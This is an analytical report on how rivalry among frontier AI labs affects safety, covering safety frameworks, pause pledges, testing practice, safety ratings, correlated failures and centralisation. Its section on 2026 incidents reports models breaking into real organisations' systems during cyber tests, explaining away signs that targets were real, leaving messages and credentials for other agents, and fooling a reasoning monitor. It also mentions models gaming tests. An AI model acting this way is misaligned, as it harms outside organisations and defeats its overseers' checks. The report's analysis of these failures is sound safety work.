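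Accidents in frontier AI would harm outsiders, as they do in nuclear power and banking. However, frontier AI lacks the inspection that accompanied the reactor sales. Amodei's proposals would let the American government block risky training, much as the NRC can close a reactor, but they aren't law. The reactor evidence therefore can't show that competition between labs would be safe under weaker oversight.

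Outside evaluators could help fill the gap, but the garages show how this might go wrong. If labs can choose their evaluators and switch after a bad result, more competition between evaluators could make them more lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to labs and paying the evaluators from a common fund. This wouldn't require concentration among developers, because the number of evaluators can be chosen separately from the number of labs.

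Safety problems can be harder to notice in an AI model than in a reactor. A reactor's safety systems automatically record an emergency shutdown, which costs the owner money even if nobody outside the plant is in danger. An AI model that evades monitoring may keep working and earning revenue. The lab might have to investigate to find the problem, then give up sales to fix it, so the profit motive that may have made reactors safer could work against safety in AI.

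AI labs may have some of the shared interest that led nuclear operators to form INPO, since a serious accident at one lab could bring strict rules for all of them. But the threat of strict rules could weaken as the economy comes to depend on AI, just as it weakened for banks. The labs also compete for the same customers and researchers, so giving a rival frank advice about its safety problems could hurt a lab more than it hurt a utility to advise one in another state.

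The reactor studies are also about running existing machines. By the time of the sales, engineers had studied these designs for decades, and an owner needed the NRC's permission to raise a reactor's maximum power. No owner stood to gain much by being first to build a much more powerful reactor. AI developers do compete to be first with much more powerful models, so a lab's good record with its current models is weaker evidence about its next model than a reactor's record is about that reactor's next year.

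## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they plan to use if they find any. These frameworks give some direct evidence of how rivalry affects safety effort, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do.

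### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. This applies to systems that are dangerous in the areas the framework covers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

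The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 100, and two careful labs with this rule both score 80. If a third lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30, the careful labs could drop to just above 30, but no further. The least careful lab therefore sets the minimum for the others, and an industry with more labs is more likely to include a careless one. If each rival has a 5% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% with two rivals and 34% with eight.

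Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to misuse. If equally capable public models have few safeguards, Google considers the extra risk from releasing its own model to be low. This makes some sense for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains less from a second, but it makes less sense for loss of control, because a second system could escape even if the first didn't.

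Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Its criteria for safely releasing models that could automate AI research or resist oversight don't mention rivals' safeguards, though Google may judge its protection against theft of the weights by comparing it with other companies'. OpenAI's clause applies to self-improving AI and weapons alike.

Both clauses show that the companies expect a rival's carelessness to affect how much protection is worthwhile, but neither is evidence that a company has lowered its safeguards.

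### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training temporarily if its models' capabilities outran its safety procedures. The commitment was in its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, but not in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping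 alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

This is the clearest evidence that rivalry changes a developer's safety commitments, because the developer gives rivalry as the reason. But competition is a more flattering reason than cost, and other things may have contributed. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a dangerous level of skill at AI research. The old pledge might soon have forced a costly pause even without a close rival.

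The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
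| All competitors with highly capable models clearly have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's model, which uses its lead for safety. None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous case in the race models. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, so that promise is less likely to apply in a crowded industry.

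Anthropic's new policy promises more disclosure but less restraint than the old one. The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve it. Anthropic made clear in an April update that it can still pause if it wants to.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings by seven outside experts, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

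### A pause in the middle of a race

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its stated reasons were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

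The pause shows that competition doesn't always prevent a lab from slowing down. OpenAI says its new security measures caused great cost and delay, but the short pause evidently didn't push the company out of the leading group, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index by late October.

However, the danger to OpenAI itself was unusually direct. An AI system that breaks out during training can expose its developer to lawsuits, new rules and the loss of its own secrets, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. The two-week pause was also much shorter than the year-long delays in Gan's model. The episode is therefore good evidence that labs will accept a small sacrifice after a warning, but weak evidence that one would give up its competitive position to prevent a more distant disaster.

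### How much time labs spend on testing

Changes in testing time are harder to document. Anthropic's policy originally required a round of thorough tests every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and then doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The revised policy also required a new round whenever a model's effective computing power, which includes improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. The longer interval made scheduled tests less frequent without shortening them, and fewer but more careful rounds could find more problems.

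The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI significantly shortened its safety reviews after releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had few close rivals then and has several now, so these reports fit the theory that a shorter lead makes a developer less careful. But OpenAI has also automated much of its testing, which could let it do the same work in less time. Every model that its safety framework covers goes through automated tests, and experts carry out slower investigations only if OpenAI's safety advisers want more evidence.

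Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if Google finds meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. This leaves a lot to Google's judgement when it releases four models in seven weeks, as it did in autumn 2026.

The same amount of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A lab would probably have had to test more to keep the same chance of finding a dangerous capability.

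*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows how weaker testing delays a warning. In its model, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a danger threshold is 1 − e⁻ʳᵈ, where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far past the threshold the system has gone. With both at 1, the chance is 63%. If competition led labs to halve their investment in testing and *r* fell to 0.5, the chance would be 39%, and the system would have to go twice as far past the threshold before the chance returned to 63%. The paper names competition as one possible cause of weak testing, but it relies on simulations rather than observations of labs.

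No lab appears to publish how many days it spends testing each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing times fell across the industry or only at one company.

### Competition that raises standards

Companies also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, partly as an example for other developers. OpenAI soon followed, and Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and describes the features the policies share.

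Governments helped to spread these policies. Bova and colleagues note that 18 companies agreed to write similar ones in connection with an international summit in Seoul. The policies also influenced governments, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary policy at one company can therefore become a minimum standard for its rivals. But copying can also lower standards, and the four companies that weakened their pledges may have influenced each other.

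Labs have also allowed more outside testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will also accept embedded evaluators without waiting for an industry-wide rule. A lab that refused such testing might now look careless by comparison.

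Labs also publish safety research that their rivals can use. Anthropic, for example, has published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Arrow's argument implies that companies will tend to underinvest in findings that are easy to copy, so labs must gain something else from publishing, perhaps a better reputation with researchers, officials or customers. This gives them a reason to compete over research they can show publicly, which isn't necessarily the research that matters most.

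The evidence on business customers is indirect. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and links to unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and strong competition from Astra. Customers seem to react to faults they notice, but this doesn't show that they would react to less visible dangers.

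### Which companies score best

The *AI Safety Index* gives a rough comparison of nine AI companies, which its panel graded on 37 indicators using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers preparation for the most extreme risks, including loss of control. The scores and grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Score | Overall grade since December 2025 | Existential safety |
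|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+, unchanged | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ to C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C, unchanged | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D to D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D to D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D−, unchanged | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D to F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D to F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F, first rating | F |

Companies with more capable models tend to have better safety scores. The three companies with the best safety scores also make the three most capable models. If safety and capability were unrelated, the chance that the same three of the nine companies would top both lists would be 1 in 84. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also in the same order on both lists at the end of 2026, but with only three companies this could easily be luck.

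Being ahead may make a company more careful. Leading labs attract more attention from governments and journalists, and they have more reason to prepare for dangerous capabilities because they expect to reach them first. Founding purpose could also explain the pattern. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI from the start. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The ratings can't separate the two explanations because the companies that lead in capability also share similar founding aims.

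A founding purpose also doesn't fully protect a company from competition. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an independent trust that can elect most of the board and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Few companies have stronger protection against impatient investors, yet Anthropic still dropped its pledge and gave competition as a reason.

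Profits and parent companies explain less. Google, Meta and Alibaba all make large profits from other businesses, but their scores range from 2.01 to 0.87. Companies without such a parent include both the best and worst performers. Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter and scored higher, but comparable market shares aren't available for all nine companies. Local regulation doesn't reliably predict scores either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union.

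The ratings partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company without a published framework is likely to score badly even if its engineers are careful. Product recalls have the opposite bias, since a secretive carmaker can look safer than an open one. Neither measure shows how likely a company's systems are to cause harm.

### What labs spend on safety

There are no comparable public figures for how much the labs spend on safety research. OpenAI does estimate that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a lab used 30% of its computing power for such activity, monitoring would take another 6%. But OpenAI hasn't said what share of its computing power goes to the activity it monitors, and monitoring is only one part of safety work.

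Gan's model assumes that labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety research, but nobody outside the labs can check whether they do. The labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety research. Training an AI model to be honest about its mistakes could count as safety research, product development or both.

The number of safety teams at a developer doesn't show how much safety work it does. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided its work on cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control among other units, as the technology writer Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*. The amount of work could have shrunk, grown or stayed the same after the change.

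Financial slack is easier to estimate. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before its share sale, but had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It could afford far more safety research this year, but it needs rapid growth to pay for that computing power. A long pause would threaten that growth in a way that hiring more safety researchers wouldn't.

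### The case for competing from the frontier

Companies that worry about AI often argue that they must build the strongest models to make the technology safer. Anthropic wants to study the risks on its own models, set an example and influence policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI (Fortune, September 2026). He also warned that racing towards AI that builds its own successors is risky.

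*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, rejects this argument in Anthropic's case. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

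The documents support part of the accusation. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy and its reasons. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus also supports the charge of racing. On that reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to argue for staying at the frontier, whether or not this makes AI safer. Some signatories have commercial interests too. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

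The safety ratings don't settle the dispute. Anthropic scored higher than every other company, but its grades of C+ overall and D+ for existential safety do not show that it is safe. Even a lab more careful than its rivals could increase the total danger if its presence makes them hurry.

In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To bring it back to 53%, a careful third lab's safety research would have to cut the industry's cumulative hazard by about 45%, even if nobody sped up in response. The exact number depends on Gan's assumptions, but it shows that a lab can't justify joining a race just by publishing some useful research.

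Closing Anthropic wouldn't simply undo the effects of its joining the race, because its researchers and chips might go to OpenAI and Google, and its rivals would keep whatever they had learned from it. But Kaplan's claim that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone is too strong if Gan's model is even roughly right. In that model, when one of three identical labs slows to the coordinated pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Anthropic could reply that its rivals are less careful than it is, so its absence would do more harm than the model accounts for. Whether that is true depends on how much the labs differ, which neither side has measured.

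The need for research access has also become a weaker argument for building frontier models. Studying the most capable models once required working for a company that built them. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research can now do some of this work inside OpenAI without training a rival model, but they depend on OpenAI's permission. A law that guaranteed access would make their position more secure and weaken the argument further, but it wouldn't give outside researchers the influence that a leading lab has over its competitors.

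### What better evidence would look like

The developers' behaviour can't show how much competition affects safety, partly because there are few developers and they watch each other closely. Four companies weakened their pledges, but if three were following the first, their decisions are closer to one independent observation than to four.

Capabilities also rose the whole time. If a model needed 10 days of testing in 2024 and its successor needs 20, a lab that spends 15 has increased its testing time by half but does only three quarters of the necessary work. Laws also changed over the same period. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), so some recent precautions may be due more to regulation than to competition.

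There is also no monopolist to compare these companies with. OpenAI in early 2023 is perhaps the closest case, since it had a long lead with GPT-4. It reportedly spent longer on safety reviews then than it did later, but it also had less experience, fewer automated tests and a much weaker model.

A more useful record would list, for every release, how many days the lab tested it, how many people worked on the testing, what they found and whether safety concerns caused a delay. It would also include the share of computing power that went to safety research, using the same definition for every lab. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect this information and delay publication if it contained trade secrets.

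Researchers could compare the testing of models released just after a rival's surprise launch with the testing of models released at quieter times. A model's capabilities change little in a few weeks, so a sudden drop in testing after such launches would be much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a decline over several years. Researchers could also follow labs that fall far behind or pull far ahead, since a long lead is the closest the industry is likely to come to a monopoly without a merger.

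## Many separate chances of failure or one shared flaw

Even if rivals had no effect on how careful each lab was, the number of labs would still affect the risk of losing control. Six labs have more chances to make a fatal mistake than three, but it is also more likely that at least one of them has a safe system that could help stop another lab's dangerous one. Which effect matters more depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster and whether labs tend to fail together.

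### How failures combine

Suppose each of *n* labs has a probability *p* of building a system that escapes its control, and one lab's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. If a single escape is enough for disaster, the world is safe only if every lab succeeds, so:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 20%, the risk is 49% with three labs and 74% with six. This resembles the version of Gan's model in which each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger.

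If one sound lab can contain everyone else's systems, a disaster happens only when all the labs fail:

risk = *p*ⁿ

The risk is then 0.8% for three labs and 0.006% for six.

At the opposite extreme from independence, either all labs have the same flaw or none does. The risk is then 20% under both rules, however many labs there are. Real labs are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a flaw that affects every lab has a 10% chance of occurring, and each lab also has an 11.1% chance of a flaw of its own. Each lab still has a 20% chance of failing.

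| How the labs fail | One failure is enough, three labs | One failure is enough, six labs | All must fail, three labs | All must fail, six labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 49% | 74% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| Partly together | 37% | 56% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Labs' failures are correlated when a shared design, method or supplier makes them fail together. If one lab's failure is enough to cause loss of control, correlation lowers the risk because the failures overlap. But correlation removes most of the benefit of having several labs if they can contain each other's failures. In the partly correlated case, adding labs could not bring the risk below the 10% chance of the shared flaw.

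Rivalry could also change *p*. If going from three labs to six made each lab hurry and raised *p* from 20% to 30%, the risk would be 88% when one failure is enough. When all six must fail, and their failures are independent, the risk would be 0.07%, far below the 0.8% for three labs at 20%. But a race puts pressure on every lab. If they all responded by skipping the same test, their failures would no longer be independent, and the risk of all six failing could be as high as 30%.

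### Weakest links and best shots

Protection against an escaped AI system is a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines as something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when neighbours each build one stretch of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when several laboratories develop a vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

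Suppose three labs' safety efforts score 80, 60 and 30. If one escaped AI system is enough to cause disaster, everyone's protection depends on the lowest score. Raising that score to 40 would help everyone, but raising the best lab's score to 90 would not, so a minimum standard would do more good than extra research at the leading lab. If the best lab can contain the other labs' systems, protection depends on its score of 80 instead, and the government should support that lab.

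The two rules also give labs different incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, a careful lab has little reason to do more than the least careful one, because the extra effort is wasted. Under the best-shot rule, each lab would rather wait for another to pay for the best defence.

Nobody knows which rule fits loss of control better. To contain another lab's system, a sound lab would need a comparably capable system, enough computing power and enough time. It would also need permission to act on other people's machines, or customers who would use its system for defence. A developer with a lead of several years might build something that no rival could contain. A short lead is therefore safer in this respect, although in most race models it makes labs less careful.

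In one small case, a model from one developer helped in responding to an attack by another developer's models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese open model because commercial American models refused to process records containing live attack code. Having an extra developer helped Hugging Face analyse the attack, but that is much easier than stopping one.

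### The most optimistic developer decides

A single developer can also make a deliberate decision that affects everyone, such as publishing a model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such decisions tend to go wrong as more people are able to make them. Suppose several developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published. They all want what is best for the world, but each makes some error in judging the consequences. If just one of them is too optimistic, that developer will publish a harmful model.

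In the paper's main example, publication has a true value of −1, and developers' estimates differ from it by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. One developer acting alone would have a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

This can happen even if no one is selfish and the average estimate is exactly right, because whoever has the highest estimate decides whether to publish. Sharing the profits of AI more equally could slow a race to win them, but it wouldn't remove this problem. Commercial motives could make it worse, since a company that trails the leaders may publish its weights to attract users.

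Open-weight models fit the theory well, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copies. Concentration would reduce the number of developers who could make the mistake of publishing a dangerous model, but merging the leading labs would achieve little if the labs behind them kept publishing. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, so if only the leading labs held back, that might not delay the publication of a dangerous capability for long.

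Publishing the model also increases the number of organisations that could lose control of it. If 1,000 organisations ran copies and each independently had a 0.1% chance of losing control, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. All the copies would share any flaw from training, but security and monitoring would differ between organisations.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence before acting, or demand a larger expected benefit when others could also act. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of two people should act only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54, and each of four people only above 1. People can also agree to follow a group decision. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain genetic engineering experiments until a conference the following year agreed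 on safety guidelines.

The same problem can block a good agreement. If a pause would be beneficial but each of five labs has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. If the labs' errors are independent, a binding majority vote would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 3%, compared with 16% for a monopolist deciding alone. More labs can therefore improve a decision if none of them can act against the majority.

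Group decisions can also stop people who are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that history supports more conformity. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. History is also a poor guide to mistakes that nobody could survive, because none can have happened yet.

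### What makes labs fail alike

A disease can destroy a whole field planted with only one variety. The equivalent for computer systems is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same algorithm or on algorithms with common parts. This is why Vipra and Korinek worry about an economy that runs on only a few models.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to manage medicines, and every model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If they all use one model, there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail. If they split equally among five models with independent flaws, there is a 23% chance that at least 20 fail, but only about a 1 in 3 million chance that all of them do. The average number of failing hospitals is five in both cases. Using several models is therefore safer if the country can cope with 20 failures but not with 100.

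Five suppliers give this protection only if their models have different weaknesses. The leading labs train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Researchers who move between labs bring their assumptions, including mistaken ones. Some developers also train their models on the answers that rivals' models give. Google reported that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to clone its Gemini chatbot, in one case by prompting it more than 100,000 times (Ars Technica, *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*, 2026). A model trained this way could inherit the other model's faults as well as its skills.

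These similarities would cause different kinds of failure. A fault in a widely used chip might let attackers into several labs, while a training method that rewards task completion too strongly could give the labs' models the same unintended goals. Shared tests are dangerous because they can miss the same problem at every lab. If three labs use independent tests that each miss a dangerous trait half the time, there is a 12.5% chance that all three miss it. If they use the same test, the chance is 50%.

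Market concentration is a poor measure of how similar AI systems are. Ten labs using the same methods could produce models that fail together almost as reliably as models from one lab, while a single lab could train several models in different ways. But it would have to maintain that variety deliberately, and managers might see it as wasteful duplication.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run with the same start-up, Irregular. The models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. Irregular meant to keep them off the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In some tests, the fictional target also shared a name with a real company.

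Anthropic (2026) describes four such incidents, each involving a different model. Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. CTV News reports that a Meta model exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, and OpenAI (2026) says one of its models broke into a real website.

This is strong evidence that a common supplier can make labs fail together. If four labs each had an independent 5% chance of a leaky test environment, the chance that all four had one would be 1 in 160,000. If they all used the same environment, it would be 5%, or 1 in 20. The Next Web describes the arrangement as a "single point of failure".

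Irregular argued that the labs' disclosures "refer to the same underlying issue" and didn't describe materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. The distinction matters for judging how correlated the failures were, because the misconfiguration gave every model a similar opportunity but the models didn't all use it in the same way.

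| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used access it gained from a system that installed it, while repeatedly describing the environment as simulated |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into outside systems, but stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
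| Google's Gemini models | Entered three companies' systems but took no information, apparently because they recognised that these were the wrong systems |

Google says its model "acted appropriately". The three Claude models behaved differently from each other despite sharing a developer. However, the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually continued its attack. Anthropic found that its models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and keep pursuing the task.

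A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a better comparison because it gave seven models similar challenges. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that went beyond what the testers had authorised, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
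| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If all the models had shared the same weakness to the same degree, about three or four runs in each row would have gone wrong. The actual difference suggests the models' tendencies were far from perfectly correlated, at least on this task.

But the runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. One developer's failure can therefore make another's more likely even if their models share no flaw, a possibility that the formulas for independent failures leave out.

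OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had a different cause from the Irregular cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that the OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Fixing Irregular's configuration wouldn't have prevented that.

The incidents are better evidence about testing than about ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The incidents may also seem more closely clustered than they were, because several labs looked for the same kind of failure at the same time.

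A shared supplier can make a failure more widespread, but it can also make the repair faster. Irregular protected several labs at once by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests. With four suppliers, four organisations would have had to find and fix the problem.

### Finding a rival's mistakes

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to review about 141,000 test runs, and the review found Anthropic's first three incidents. The intrusions had gone undetected until then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). Anthropic published the results within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. A monopolist would have had no rival's disclosure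 to prompt such a review.

Suppose each of three labs has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw that affects them all. If they search independently and share their findings, the chance that they all learn of it is 88%. Detection then follows the best-shot rule, meaning one lab's success is enough for all of them, so it improves with every lab that searches in a different way. If they keep their findings secret, each still has only a 50% chance of learning about the flaw.

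Labs don't always share what they know. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but felt they didn't require public disclosure. Google confirmed them in September after a *Wall Street Journal* report. A legal duty to report serious incidents would help rival labs learn from each other's mistakes, and would also expose a monopolist's mistakes to outside researchers.

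A company can sometimes get an independent check without involving another company. Anthropic showed pieces of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the same model, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's original reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Checks designed by different people can therefore make the same error if they rely on the same misleading account.

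Outside evaluators can also share lessons between labs, but a single trusted evaluator could miss the same problem at every lab. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and AISI wants METR to review its own. Using a second evaluator for some of this work would cost more, but would make it less likely that the same problem goes unnoticed at every lab.

### Guarding the weights

Theft of a model's weights could lead to a loss of control, because the original developer can't monitor a stolen copy or shut it down. It would also shorten the developer's lead and leave less time for caution. A thief needs only one copy, so the single-failure formula applies. If each of six labs has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 47%.

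Davidson and Hadshar consider whether a single project, in which one organisation does all frontier AI development in a country or alliance, would be more secure than several labs. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might attract stronger attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller labs combined.

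It also matters which model is stolen. Replacing six labs with a single project that had a 20% chance of losing its weights would reduce the chance of any theft from 47% to 20%. But it would raise the chance of losing the most capable model from 10% to 20%, because a thief who robbed one of the six labs at random would usually get a weaker model. The single project would then be better at preventing the spread of moderately dangerous models, but worse at protecting the most capable one.

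Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is more likely to keep weights away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive. They consider its overall effect on security unclear. The government could instead provide or require strong security at every lab. If that reduced each lab's risk of theft from 10% to 2%, the chance of a theft from at least one of six labs would be about 11%, and separate companies could still act as checks on each other.

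## A single AI project and the danger of concentrated power

If one organisation did all frontier AI development in the West, no American lab would have to hurry to compete with another. But that organisation would be more powerful than any lab is today, and no Western rival would be able to check its work. A government that merged the labs would therefore be accepting a greater danger from concentrated power in the hope of reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

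Supporters of a single project have different aims. In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". Others hope that a single project would develop AI more slowly, though that might be hard if the project was founded to win a race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

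Hastings-Woodhouse explains that an American president might be able to create such a project without nationalising any company. On a literal reading, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could then take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. In practice, this might need approval from Congress or the courts.

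### Racing at home and with China

Davidson and Hadshar weigh the arguments for and against merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

Merging American labs into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow the labs even if they stayed separate. Rivalry can also raise safety standards. Any assessment of a single project should therefore compare it with several regulated labs as well as with an unrestrained race.

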